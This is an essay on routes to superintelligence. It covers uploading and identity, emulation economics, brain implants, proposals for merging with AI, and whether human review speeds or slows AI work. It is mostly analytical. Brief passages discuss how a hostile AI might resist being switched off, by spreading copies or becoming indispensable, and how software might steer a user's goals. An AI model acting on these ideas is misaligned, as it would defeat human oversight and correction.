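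Instant replacement differs from scanning mainly in where the new brain is. Schneider and Joseph Corabi find it implausible that a person could jump from a brain to a computer without passing through the space between them. Wiley and Koene answer that replacing a single neuron also involves a jump, because the device that takes over its function is 10 to 100 micrometres away. For 86 billion neurons, the jumps add up to between 860 and 8,600 kilometres. The total is not very persuasive, since no single neuron's function moves more than 100 micrometres. But their argument still has force, because if identity can survive a jump of that size, it is hard to see why a jump of a few metres should destroy it.

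Instant and gradual replacement differ only in speed. Even gradual replacement would be quite fast, since finishing in 100 days would mean replacing about 10,000 neurons a second. Someone who thinks that only the slow version preserves identity has to say how fast the replacement must be for the person to die, or else say that intermediate speeds produce a mixture of the old person and a new one, even though the resulting brain is identical at every speed.

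One could reply that survival requires a continuous stream of consciousness, which destructive scanning interrupts. Wiley and Koene regard this as speculation, because no physical test of the finished brain could show whether the stream had continued. Their argument supports treating destructive scanning and gradual replacement alike, but it does not show that a person would survive either. Someone certain that scanning kills the original person could accept every step of the argument and conclude that gradual replacement also kills them, but slowly.

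### When two copies wake

Now suppose technicians destroy Anna's brain while scanning it, then start two emulations of it. Each remembers her childhood and her walk to the clinic, but within a minute they are thinking different thoughts.

According to the psychological theory of identity, Anna survives as whoever continues her memories, character and intentions. She can forget parts of her life and still survive, because these links can overlap. In an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid, an old general remembers being a young officer but not being a boy. The officer did remember being the boy, so a chain of memories connects the general to the boy.

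Both copies have an equally good chain to Anna, but they cannot both be her. If they were, they would be the same person, yet one could be switched off while the other carried on. Defenders of the theory can add that Anna survives only if she has a single successor. But then her survival would depend on whether the second computer failed to start, even though the first copy would be exactly the same in either case.

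If identity instead depends on the continued life of the body or brain, neither copy is Anna, who died in the scanner. If the scan had been harmless, the woman leaving the clinic would be Anna and the emulation would be somebody else. Gradual replacement is a harder case for this theory. Living bodies replace most of their molecules without dying, but through their own metabolism and with material of the same kind. There is no obvious proportion of artificial neurons at which a brain stops being the original one.

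The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from similar cases that what matters in survival is "Relation R", the psychological connection between a person and whoever comes after, rather than identity. Wiley and Koene describe one of these cases, in which surgeons separate the two halves of a brain and each half lives on in its own body. Relation R can hold with two people at once, so in Parfit's view Anna would have what matters even if neither copy was her. Once everyone knew how the copies were connected to her, there might be no further fact about which of them she "really" was.

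Parfit's view is less comforting for an original who survives the scan. Before the scan, Anna could look forward to two successors, herself and the emulation. Afterwards, the surviving Anna has experiences that the emulation will never remember, and she becomes no more intelligent if the emulation's intelligence increases tenfold. If the clinic offered to kill her painlessly because it had a copy, she would have good reason to refuse.

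Wiley and Koene mostly set this case aside, but they point out that gradual replacement could also leave the original intact. If surgeons kept every neuron they removed alive and later reassembled the old brain, there would be an organic Anna and an artificial one. Duplication is therefore not a problem only for scanning.

Schneider's doubts also apply to people who merge with AI without uploading. If a person is essentially a living brain, replacing more and more of it with chips could eventually end her life. If she is a pattern of memories and character, a large enough enhancement could change the pattern until it was no longer hers. Either could happen gradually, without ever feeling like dying.

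Growing up suggests that a person can survive slow change. Wiley and Koene note that an eighty-year-old may have no psychological connection left to the child she once was, yet nobody says the child died. But growing up is weak evidence that someone would survive a device that rewrote her values or replaced most of her memories within a year. Schneider's concern is therefore much less serious for an implant that moves a cursor than for a merger that would produce superintelligence.

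### Who bears the gains

The answers to the two questions determine whose intelligence an upload would increase.

| | Same person as the one scanned | Different person |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | The scanned person bears the gains and experiences them | A new person bears the gains, while the original is dead or no cleverer than before |
| No experience | The emulation bears the gains and continues the person's memories and plans, but nobody experiences them | An unconscious machine bears the gains, and the original is dead or no cleverer than before |

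The lower-left outcome is possible only if memory and character are enough for identity, even without conscious experience. Parfit would object to the division into columns, because he thought psychological connection mattered more than being the same person. In his view, being replaced by a new person with strong psychological links to the original might be almost as good as surviving.

Genetic enhancement of embryos raises neither doubt in this form. An enhanced child would have a living human brain, so there would be no special reason to doubt that she was conscious. She would also be a new person from the start, so the procedure would not need to preserve an existing person's identity. But it would not make anyone alive today more intelligent.

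## Who would own, control and benefit from the added intelligence

An enhanced child would receive the whole gain from her altered genes, but her parents would have made the choice and paid for it. Benson-Tilsen counts the child's inability to consent among the drawbacks of changing embryos, since the other methods he discusses work on adults who can agree to them. He answers that the same techniques could also make the child exceptionally healthy and sane. She would probably be glad of that, but it doesn't settle whether her parents may expect something in return for their money, such as her taking up a career in science.

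Once she grew up, a genetically enhanced person would have firmer control over her added intelligence than an upload or a cyborg would. Nobody could copy her, switch her off or withdraw a software update, and she would own her wages.

### What other people gain from enhanced children

Adults alive today would benefit only indirectly, and some advantages would not reach them at all. Suppose 10,000 people apply for 1,000 university places. If one applicant gains ten IQ points, her chances improve at somebody else's expense, but if all of them gain ten points, the same 1,000 people get in. By contrast, a cure for a disease helps everyone who catches the disease, including people whose families never used a fertility clinic.

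Most uses of intelligence bring some gains at other people's expense and some that benefit society. A cleverer lawyer wins cases that another lawyer loses, but may also write contracts that prevent disputes. Parents have little reason to care which kind of gain they are buying, so they might spend heavily on genetic selection even where society gains nothing.

Scientific progress would probably be the main source of shared benefits, and Shulman and Bostrom describe human ability as a major input to it. The low use of IVF supports their view that embryo selection would change society slowly. IVF accounts for under 3% of births in the United States, so if every child born through it gained five IQ points, the average for their generation would rise by less than 0.15 points.

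Uptake of embryo selection could increase once people saw healthy children born through it. Most Americans opposed IVF until the first IVF baby was born, and then came to favour it. In 2004 only 28% approved of selecting embryos for strength or intelligence, and that figure could rise in the same way.

Gaps between families could grow much faster than average intelligence. If a small group gained ten points in each generation, and its members mostly had children with one another, they would be up to 30 points ahead after three generations. Benson-Tilsen worries that people who already wanted to escape society's rules might capture the technology, or that those with access might gradually abandon the morals everyone else shares. He thinks wide access would reduce the danger, because the majority would get better at restraining dangerous minorities.

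This is a good argument for public funding if selection ever produces large gains. A national ban could make access less equal, since rich parents could still travel to a clinic abroad.

### Why copying would drive down an emulation's wage

Emulation would change the economics far more, because an employer could copy a worker instead of hiring another. In *If Uploads Come First*, the economist Robin Hanson (1994) works out how this would affect wages, using an uploaded contract lawyer as his main example. He assumes that emulations arrive before human-level AI, so human thinking is still worth paying for.

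1. An investor offers to pay for a copy of her. The original keeps her job, her spouse and her belongings, and the copy starts with nothing.
2. She agrees if she expects the copy to find its life worth living. The copy can even start in debt and repay the cost of its hardware from its wages.
3. The copy needs no childhood or training, so it immediately competes with every other contract lawyer and pushes down their fees.
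4. She keeps agreeing to copies until the fee barely covers the hardware, the loan and the lowest standard of living she will accept.
5. If another uploaded lawyer would accept less, copies of him take the work.

Even if most uploaded lawyers refused to be copied, a few willing ones could supply any number of copies. In trades where no upload has experience, a copy could borrow money to learn the job. Wages across the economy would therefore tend to fall towards the cost of running an emulation.

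At current prices, 20,000 chips at $2 an hour each cost about $40,000 an hour. The table shows how far the price would have to fall for a copy running at human speed to cost no more than a person, and how long this would take if the price of computing halved every two years.

| Person's hourly pay | Price per chip-hour at which a copy costs the same | Fall from $2 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
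| $200 | 1 cent | 200-fold | About 15 years |
| $50 | 0.25 cents | 800-fold | About 19 years |
| $20 | 0.1 cents | 2,000-fold | About 22 years |

An emulation running at five times human speed on the same chips would do five hours of work in an hour, which would reduce each figure by between four and five years. Because a copy costs the same to run in any profession, emulations would replace people in the best-paid desk jobs first. Hanson expects jobs such as cleaning to last longer, since early uploads would lack good bodies.

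If AI came first, emulations might never be worth hiring, and Hanson's reasoning about copies would apply to AI systems instead.

### Who would receive the income

When wages fall to the cost of running an emulation, nearly everything it earns goes to whoever rents out the chips or lent the money for the copy. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, adds that people would bid against one another for chips to run more copies. This would raise the price of chips until it matched the falling wage, and the chips' owners would collect the difference.

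The first people to upload could also do very well, because they would have more experience than latecomers and a proven record. Hanson thinks billions of copies of the first few dozen might fill almost every kind of job. If the copies of one person agreed to limit their numbers, they could charge more for their work than they cost to run, much as a software company does with its programs.

Hanson uses this to argue against delaying uploads. Computers would keep improving during the delay, so the first uploads could copy themselves more cheaply, run faster and build up a larger lead. But his argument covers only part of the effect on inequality, because a delay would also give everyone else time to acquire shares and governments time to write laws.

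He expects total wealth to rise so much that people who never uploaded could stop working and still get richer, if they owned enough property or shares. A woman whose future earnings are worth $900,000 and whose shares are worth $100,000 would need her shares to rise tenfold in value to make up for losing those earnings, while someone with no shares would be left with nothing.

Hanson suggests that people protect themselves by selling part of their future wages in exchange for shares. Governments could also tax uploads and give the money to those who lost out. He admits that political systems often fail to make such deals, even when everybody could gain.

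### Limits on copying, legal rights and shares

The bioethicist James Hughes called Hanson's scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Their 2006 exchange appears in Hanson and Hughes (2007), *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"*. Hughes wanted limits on copying, a guaranteed basic income, and labour laws, including one requiring uploads to spend at least 30% of their processing time on themselves.

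Hanson replied that any law keeping uploads' wages far above the cost of running them would prevent most possible uploads from existing. He counts this as a moral loss, because their lives would have been worth living. Hughes answered that only people who already exist have rights. His position requires little more than the common view that parents do not wrong the children they decide not to have.

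Enforcement is a more serious problem for Hughes. People might make copies in secret, and a country that limited copying could quickly fall behind one that did not. Shulman mentions economic models in which an emulation economy doubles every few weeks. At that speed, a cautious country would have very little time to persuade its rivals to adopt the same limits.

Copying also makes it hard to say who would be poor. If a million copies of one person had $1,000 each, every copy would be poor, but together they would own a billion dollars. Hanson leans towards treating copies as separate people because they would soon diverge. Hughes called the question a very serious problem and wondered whether a legislature might need one chamber to represent personalities and another to represent bodies.

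Labour laws would protect emulations only if courts treated them as people. If an emulation were property, its owner would keep whatever it earned above its running cost. Thieves would also have a strong motive to steal one, since a single stolen copy could be duplicated into millions of hidden slaves. Hanson warns against treating emulations as property, partly because groups that live apart from the rest of society are more likely to rebel.

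Legal personhood would leave other questions open. Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, ask whether an emulation must honour a contract that only its original signed, and whether researchers may terminate an emulation that stops working. Hanson suggests in *Shulman On Superorgs* that a person could agree, before being copied, to the terms of the copy's life, including that it ends when the copy can no longer support itself financially. The copy would remember agreeing, but the original would not face that ending herself, so her consent is a weak justification for deleting the copy.

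Emulations could keep more of the income if they owned shares in the hardware. One that owned all its chips would, in effect, pay rent to itself. But each time an emulation split its savings with a new copy, each would own less, so a lineage would have to copy slowly to stay rich. Hanson expects the most successful lineages to make copies only when these bring a good long-term return. He therefore doesn't expect emulations to become as poor as possible, though he thinks they would give up most comforts that didn't make them more productive.

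### Groups of copies that act as one

In Hanson's example, a lawyer competes with her own copies. Shulman thinks groups of copies would do better if their members cared more about shared aims than about their own survival. He calls such a group a superorganism.

A superorganism's main advantage would be the freedom to delete its members. An operator could start a copy from a rested, saved state for each short task and delete it afterwards. Shulman estimates that this could multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. A superorganism could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways and delete all but the best.

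Most people would refuse to live as emulations that are copied and deleted, but an employer would need only a few who accepted it. Someone might regard deletion as no worse than forgetting an evening, provided a copy from that morning carried on. A soldier might accept deletion for her country. Once groups of emulations who accepted deletion had even a modest advantage, they could outbid other emulations for chips.

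Shulman thinks the political consequences could be greater still. A government could test an emulation's loyalty, then use copies of it to staff its army, police and civil service. It could replace each copy with a fresh one before the copy's views had time to change. It might have enough copies to assign one to watch every resident. He notes that a government could use this power to enforce a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent.

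He also sees a possible benefit for peace. Two countries that distrusted each other could set up inspection teams containing copies loyal to each side. If the countries regularly returned the inspectors to an earlier saved state, neither would have to worry about the inspectors carrying its secrets home.

Hanson doubts that superorganisms would grow this large. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he argues that copies in different jobs would learn different things, and that merging this knowledge into one mind may be impossible. A group that kept returning to a single version would therefore innovate less. Property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same coordination without shared values. He accepts that copies of one highly trained worker would cooperate more easily, but expects this to make organisations only somewhat larger.

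His objection is convincing for most businesses, which need varied skills and new ideas, but weaker for an army or police force, where a ruler may value loyalty more than innovation. Shulman's worry about dictatorship therefore doesn't depend on superorganisms taking over the whole economy.

### Whom to upload first

If a few early uploads could become billions of workers or officials, the choice of whom to upload first would matter a great deal. Feygin and colleagues propose a process that borrows from astronaut selection. Candidates would be volunteers aged 21 to 65 from anywhere in the world. After personality and values tests, the finalists would live with the researchers for as long as the project could afford.

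Selection for uploading would favour people who are kind, dislike conflict and have little interest in power. It would exclude anyone with a conviction for violent crime, a serious brain injury or certain psychiatric diagnoses. Members of the research team and their relatives could not apply, because they might feel pressure to volunteer. Ideally, several AI safety researchers would upload together, so that they could restrain one another if one began to behave dangerously.

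Volunteers would also give up their own privacy and that of everyone they had known well, because an upload would carry those people's secrets. Feygin and colleagues therefore suggest asking close relatives for consent too.

Investors would probably use different criteria. Hanson expects them to look for capable people with extreme and pliable values, who would work for very low pay and reliably repay their loans. He also suggests that the first uploads might be people whose brains are already in cryonic storage, if legal permission to dissect those brains were easier to get.

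The careful process would therefore achieve little unless the people running it also controlled later uploads and copying. Some of its criteria would suit a bad employer equally well, since a person who avoids conflict might be easy to exploit. Feygin and colleagues leave open what should happen after the first uploads, when the procedure might be available only to the wealthy.

### Implants: the wearer and the firm

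An implant adds intelligence to a living person with full legal rights, but that person may not control the device. Its maker usually owns the software and decides when to update it, and may also store the data. Around 2020 the American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implant, which left over 350 people without a reliable source of repairs or upgrades.

Rita Leggett, an Australian woman, had come to rely on a brain implant that warned her of epileptic seizures. After its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, surgeons removed the device, although she wanted to keep it.

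Neither case involved an enhancement, but enhanced people could be just as dependent. Someone whose career relied on an implant would find it hard to refuse a higher subscription fee or new terms. Employers might also press staff to have one fitted. Hughes expected some employers to use drugs and devices to make workers more loyal, and wanted laws against this. Workers could face strong pressure even if no employer demanded an implant, because those who refused would have to compete with those who accepted.

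Existing laws on neural data mainly protect privacy. In 2021 Chile amended its constitution to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company that sells brain-reading headsets, to delete a former senator's data. Colorado and California both added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. California's law lets people ask a company to delete their neural data and limit how it uses them, while Colorado's applies only if a company uses the data to identify people.

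These laws could stop a company from selling a recording of someone's brain activity, but they do not require it to keep an implant working, publish the software or let another company take over repairs. People with enhancements would need these protections as much as privacy.

### AI with no human bearer

If engineers built a superintelligence from scratch, no human would become more intelligent as a direct result. People would benefit only through what the system produced, so how much they gained would depend on who controlled it and what its goals were.

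Most people have so far shared in economic growth mainly through wages. Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* describes a model in which machines at first do only a few jobs. They make people in the remaining jobs more productive, so wages rise. Later, machines do most jobs, and wages can fall as fast as computer prices.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* reaches a similar conclusion by treating AI that can do any job as a huge addition to the workforce. More workers mean lower wages unless capital or technology grows enough to compensate. The AI workforce can grow as fast as factories make chips, which may be much faster than companies can add other machinery and buildings.

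Total wages might not fall even if labour's share of output does, because they equal output multiplied by that share. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60 of them. If AI raised output to 1,000 units and labour's share fell to 10%, workers would receive 100 units and be better off. If the share fell to 5%, they would receive only 50. The owners of capital would receive 900 units in the first case and 950 in the second, compared with 40 before.

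Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* argues that labour's share of income might not stay high even if people keep paying extra for things that only humans can provide, such as live performances. Many other goods could stay scarce too, and people would give up more enjoyment by spending an hour at a concert if AI offered something much better to do. If labour's share fell, most people would need shareholdings, public ownership or redistributive taxes to receive a large part of the gains.

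All this assumes that the AI does what its owners want. If it pursued its own aims, even the company that built it might receive nothing.

### Which path best preserves human values?

Enhanced children would get their values much as other children do, from their families, friends and schools, though they might still disagree with their parents. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview objects that nobody knows how to raise intelligence, even in humans, without changing a mind's aims. Even so, enhanced children would grow up slowly among people who could argue with them, and there would be many such children, with different opinions.

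Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation carries a much higher risk of changing a person's values than other ways of enhancing humans. One reason is that values depend heavily on structures beneath the cortex, which vary more in their biology than the cortex does and so would take more work to model accurately. Another is that engineers would fill gaps in the model with whatever seemed to work, whereas a child's experiences fill in the details of a living brain. Emulation has to rebuild the whole brain, while other methods change part of one that already works.

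Competition could change values even if the first uploads were accurate copies. Hanson expects the values of the few people most willing to work for low pay to spread through the upload population. *The Future of Human Evolution*, by Bostrom, describes a more extreme scenario in which uploads gradually hand over parts of their thinking to standard modules that do each job better, until the economy is highly advanced but contains no conscious beings. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because each replacement could look like a sensible way to save money.

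Returning emulations to a saved state would prevent some of this drift. It would also preserve the original person's mistakes, because each reset would undo even the changes of mind that came from careful thought.

Developers have to instil good aims in an AI built from scratch. Benson-Tilsen argues that this is a narrow target, because only a small fraction of possible outcomes are good by human standards. An accurate emulation of a kind person would already care about other people, without anyone having to define kindness. Anna Salamon, presenting joint work with Shulman in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, doesn't consider emulation a stable place to stop, but thinks it might help people build safe AI.

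The advantage of starting from a human is smaller than it seems. AI systems already learn much about human values from human writing, though knowing those values is different from caring about them. Developers can also test and retrain an AI without killing a volunteer or risking harm to a volunteer's copy. Errors in an emulation's learning rules could gradually change its character, and attempts to make it more intelligent could introduce more errors.

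Starting from a human mind is therefore probably safer than starting without one, if the copy is accurate and nobody alters it much or selects heavily among its descendants. But the person would still have far more power than before, and some people behave well until they gain power over others. Months of observing a volunteer could not show how that person would act as a million copies.

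## Arguments for and against a hybrid path

A hybrid path could give a human mind some of the advantages of software without copying the brain. Living brains and digital systems would grow together, and neither would replace the other. The idea's wealthy supporters in the technology industry usually call it "merging", but they use that word for at least three different things.

### What people mean by merging

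The mildest meaning is tool use, in which a person works with AI through a screen, a keyboard or speech. In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says merging could mean electrodes in the brain or just a close friendship with a chatbot. He thought it had already begun, because phones directed what people did and search engines determined what they thought. Under Erler and Müller's distinction, AI used this way is a tool rather than a true enhancement. The added intelligence stays in the software, so the person benefits from it without possessing it.

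A stronger meaning is a brain with digital parts that take part in thinking as it happens. Without them, the person would lose some of their own mental ability. In *The Merge*, a LIFE magazine feature that shares its title with Altman's essay, Vance describes merging as the moment when human and artificial intelligence become one. He calls Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, the closest thing we have to a cyborg. In the stronger sense, Arbaugh is still mainly a tool user, because his implant moves a cursor and he does his own reasoning.

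Merging can also mean gradually becoming a wholly digital mind, as digital parts take over more of the brain's functions until no living brain is left. The result would be much like an upload, so the hybrid would only be an intermediate stage.

Evidence about one kind of hybrid is often poor evidence about another. Nearly all the data on how well people and AI work together come from people using AI as a tool, while a hybrid superintelligence in the full sense needs a brain with digital parts.

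### Pearce's case for symbiosis

David Pearce offers the most developed argument that the partnership would last. It has four premises:

1. A complete superintelligence must master both formal subjects, such as mathematics and physics, and the subjective side of the world, meaning what experiences are like.
2. Digital systems can supply almost unlimited formal knowledge through chips in the body and brain, but they have no experiences.
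3. Living brains do have experiences. Pleasure and pain make some things matter more than others, so the purposes have to come from the brain.
4. AI and enhanced people can keep improving each other.

Pearce concludes that enhanced people working with AI could reach a kind of superintelligence that software could never reach alone. He rejects Kurzweil's proposed fusion of humans and machines because he thinks uploading cannot work. He compares an upload to the written record of a chess game, which lets someone replay every move without learning what the pieces felt like, or whether there were physical pieces at all. He still considers some degree of cyborgisation plausible and perhaps inevitable.

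The second premise depends on his disputed theory of consciousness, but the argument has a gap even if that theory is right. A chess program pursues checkmate although nothing matters to it. Software could likewise pursue a large and harmful goal without feeling anything. The third premise is therefore a good reason for living brains to set the goals, but it doesn't show that they will.

The fourth premise holds only if people remain useful in a hybrid system. Pearce points out that humans and chimpanzees are fairly close genetically but differ greatly in intelligence, so small edits to a human brain might also have large effects. He takes this comparison from MIRI, which uses it to argue that small changes to an AI could make it disproportionately powerful. The comparison supports both conclusions equally, but developers can test a change to software much sooner than a change to a person.

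Pearce also argues that, even if he is wrong about digital minds, a hostile AI could not stop people from switching it off. He thinks it would have to watch and predict everyone in real time, which would take an impossible amount of computing. But it could avoid most of that work by running copies in many places, or by becoming so useful that few people wanted to switch it off.

### Kurzweil's fusion

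In outline, Kurzweil's argument for fusion is:

1. Computing power grows exponentially.
2. Implants will let people join their minds to AI.
3. By around the middle of the century, people will understand the brain well enough to scan it and run it on more durable hardware.
4. A person can survive this change of hardware.

If all four are true, there will eventually be no important difference between a biological and a nonbiological mind. Kurzweil would not see the loss of the organic brain as the loss of the person.

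In 2026 Ray Kurzweil became an adviser to Subsense, a start-up in Palo Alto. According to IBTimes Australia's *AI Pioneer Ray Kurzweil Joins Startup Building Brain Interface*, he said the aim is to "merge the smartphone with the brain", because a separate device slows people's access to AI. Subsense wants users to inhale nanoparticles that would travel to the brain, where magnetic coils in a headset would control them to read or stimulate neurons. The headset Subsense displayed was a non-working mock-up.

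Even a working version would establish only the second premise. A phone in the brain could give someone faster access to AI without bringing them any closer to living without the brain. The third and fourth premises raise all the difficulties of uploading, including Schneider's worry that gradual replacement might slowly end a person's life.

### Musk's and Altman's case

Elon Musk and Sam Altman argue for merging with AI mainly from fear of being left behind. Erler and Müller summarise the usual argument that AI will make people obsolete unless they greatly augment themselves by merging with it. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* similarly suggests that people will need to merge with machines faster to keep their collective grasp on the world.

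Musk adds an argument about speed, which he repeated in an interview in September 2026. The Chinese business news site 每经网's *下一个10年押注人类带宽 马斯克布局生物增强* (2026) reports its main steps:

1. People communicate at no more than about 100 bits a second, while computers exchange trillions.
2. Even a friendly AI would find this painfully slow, as if a person were talking to a tree.
3. Anything that speeds up human communication brings people and machines into closer alignment.

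Better brain interfaces would therefore make AI safer as well as more useful, but the speed gap between people and computers is very large. By Musk's figures, computers communicate at least ten billion times faster than people. An implant that made people a thousand times faster would still leave them at least ten million times slower than computers, and human thought itself may run at only about ten bits a second. If a gap that large makes an AI ignore people, no likely implant will solve the problem, and people don't need an implant to stay safe from an AI that can follow slow instructions faithfully.

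In October, Musk wrote that Neuralink's implant could eventually transmit information faster than speech or typing, which goes well beyond his company's products. NDTV Profit's *Neuralink Working On Technologies That Could Alter How People Perceive And Interact* describes this as a long-term ambition.

That month, Neuralink's engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a person with ALS who can no longer speak or move unaided. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026) reports that the participant can silently say "Hey, Neuralink" and think of a task. Grok, an AI model from another of Musk's companies, then takes control of the computer and carries it out. This could greatly help someone who is paralysed. But the participant supplies a request and Grok supplies the added intelligence, so this is tool use with a brain interface as the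 input device.

Altman's argument is about conflict:

1. Unless humanity destroys itself first, it will build superhuman AI.
2. People and AI would then resemble two species that both want to be dominant, although only one can be.
3. Two such species will come into conflict.
4. Merging would put everybody on one team whose members care about one another.

Altman concludes that merging is probably the best case. Otherwise, people may serve only to start up digital intelligence and then fade away.

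The last premise is doubtful, because belonging to one species has never made people a single team. Pearce argues that the greatest threat to civilisation still comes from men who make war on other men, with AI as their newest weapon. If people merged with AI, the world could just as easily contain several merged groups that hated one another. The second premise assumes that an AI would want to dominate, but whether it would depends on how developers build it.

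Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* objects that merging would mean the extinction of our species. The objection holds for a gradual transition that everyone completes, but not for befriending a chatbot, which Altman also counts as merging. The Nation (2026) reads his essay as offering effectively two outcomes, but there is at least one more, in which people keep their present minds and use AI that stays under their control. Altman would reply that nobody can stop superhuman AI from being built, but that doesn't make it impossible to control.

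He has since put the idea less dramatically. In a later essay, quoted in TechRadar's *We are past the event horizon*, he says that the merge "happens slowly". He also co-founded Merge Labs to pursue it, and the company raised $252 million from OpenAI and others in January 2026. Another founder, Alex Blania, considers such a device as important as artificial general intelligence because it would make AI meaningful to people, according to Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*.

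Merge Labs plans to read brain activity with ultrasound, which passes through centimetres of tissue but cannot resolve details smaller than about a tenth of a millimetre. A cube of mouse cortex that wide contains over a hundred neurons. The company therefore hopes to give neurons proteins that would make their activity easier for ultrasound to detect. Core Memory notes that no existing gene therapy could spread such proteins widely enough through the brain, and that treating one adult would cost at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Blania expects the work to take many years.

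Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reported in October that Merge Labs had not said which medical or commercial uses it planned to offer. Only about a hundred people worldwide had received an implanted interface in clinical trials.

### If the digital part does most of the work

A hybrid might become almost entirely digital without anybody deciding that it should. Suppose a person's brain contributes 1 unit of computing and does not improve, while the digital part starts at 0.01 units and doubles every year:

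| Year | Brain | Digital part | Digital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 10 | 1 | 10.24 | 91% |
| 15 | 1 | 327.68 | 99.7% |

Enhancing the brain would not help for long. Even if genetic changes made it ten times as powerful from the start, the digital part would take only about 3.3 years longer to reach any given share of the total.

But the share of computing is a poor measure of who is in charge. The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to coordinate movement, contains about 80% of a person's neurons. People born without one are usually clumsy and may have trouble with speech or learning, but they have their own personalities and aims. Similarly, a digital part could do most of the computing while the person chose the goals.

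A more useful test is whose change of mind would alter what the hybrid does. If a woman with an implant changed her goals and the digital part acted on the new ones, she would be in charge even if her brain did only 0.1% of the computing. The software would be in charge if it could change her goals more easily than she could change its goals, even if it did only 1% of the computing.

Software can influence people in this way without access to their neurons. Altman admitted in 2017 that he found it very hard to resist being steered by the algorithms behind his phone. An implant that could write to the brain might have far more influence. Erler and Müller also warn that a company could design an AI adviser to nudge its users towards choices that suit the company.

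A device that only reads the brain would still have to infer much of what its user wanted. At ten bits a second, a person could send about 36 kilobytes of instructions in an eight-hour day. A powerful system might make billions of decisions in that time, so most of them would rest on its own interpretation of the person's wishes. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) predicts that AI will infer people's intentions from limited and noisy signals. Someone who approved of the results might not notice that the software had supplied some of the intentions.

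Kitamura sets a stricter standard by assuming that consent is genuine only if the decisive processing happens in the person's own brain tissue. This limits how much someone with a purely electronic interface can consent to, so as AI improved, they could give informed approval to a shrinking fraction of what it did. Adding lab-grown brain tissue would raise the limit, but Kitamura also assumes that more added tissue means more risk to the person's identity, so reducing either the loss of consent or the risk to identity would increase the other.

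Everyday consent is less demanding than this. Patients can agree to an operation they could not perform themselves because they understand its purpose and main risks. A person could similarly approve a hybrid's aims and forbid certain actions without following every step. This would be enough if the digital part reported its important choices honestly and the person could still overrule it.

### If the person slows the system down

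Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the speed of a process when only part of it can become faster:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*) ÷ *s*)

Here *h* is the share of the original working time spent on steps a person must still do at human speed, and *s* is how many times faster the digital part does the rest. If *h* is 5%, the whole process can run at most 20 times as fast as before, even if the digital part takes no time.

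| Share that needs a person | Digital part 100 times faster | Digital part 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 times | 5 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 17 times | 20 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 50 times | 91 times | 100 times |
| 0.1% | 91 times | 500 times | 1,000 times |

A better interface would save only the time spent passing information back and forth. If half of the person's 5% went on reading and typing and the other half on thinking, an instant connection would raise the maximum speedup from 20 times to 40. Doubling the person's speed at both would have the same effect, but either gain would be much smaller than the gain from leaving the person out.

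The law limits a whole society less than it limits a single project. While a person reviews one project, the AI can work on others, and more people can review more projects at once. Total output would then depend on the number of qualified reviewers. But adding reviewers would not help with an urgent problem whose steps had to be done in order, such as defending against a fast cyberattack.

Human review is worth the delay when it prevents more harm than the delay causes. Suppose a medical research programme would take people 20 years. If people still did 5% of the work, it would take at least one year, while an unsupervised AI working 1,000 times faster would need about a week. If the resulting treatment would save 1,000 lives a month, about 12,000 people would die because of the delay. Suppose also that supervision reduces the chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.1%. Supervision would then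 save more lives on average than the delay would lose, provided the disaster would kill more than about 1.3 million people.

This favours supervising work on dangerous viruses and leaving a search for better battery materials mostly unsupervised. People could also save time by checking only the irreversible steps, though the hard part would be identifying them in advance. If these steps made up a tenth of the original checks, the human share would fall from 5% to 0.5% and the limit would rise to 200.

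### Whether people improve the result

All this assumes that a person's judgement improves the result. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this in a meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. It covered 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

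The researchers expressed each difference in standard deviations. Combinations of people and AI did 0.64 better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. This second difference depended strongly on which was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

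In one experiment, people identified birds from photographs with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 90%. In another, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached only 69%, less than the AI alone. Combining people and AI had better results in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, than in making decisions, but there were few creation tasks and their average gain could have been due to chance.

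These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because most used much weaker AI systems than those of 2026. But later studies found similar problems with language models. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult cases. Those who could use GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who used only their ordinary resources. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

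Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, asked 1,298 members of the public to assess medical scenarios. Language models given the full scenarios named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in under 35% of cases, no better than a group that did not use them. Many users left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's answers. Both are communication failures, so a better interface might reduce them.

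OpenAI's results with its research agents suggest that people still add a great deal on harder and longer work. It is unclear how long this will last as AI improves.

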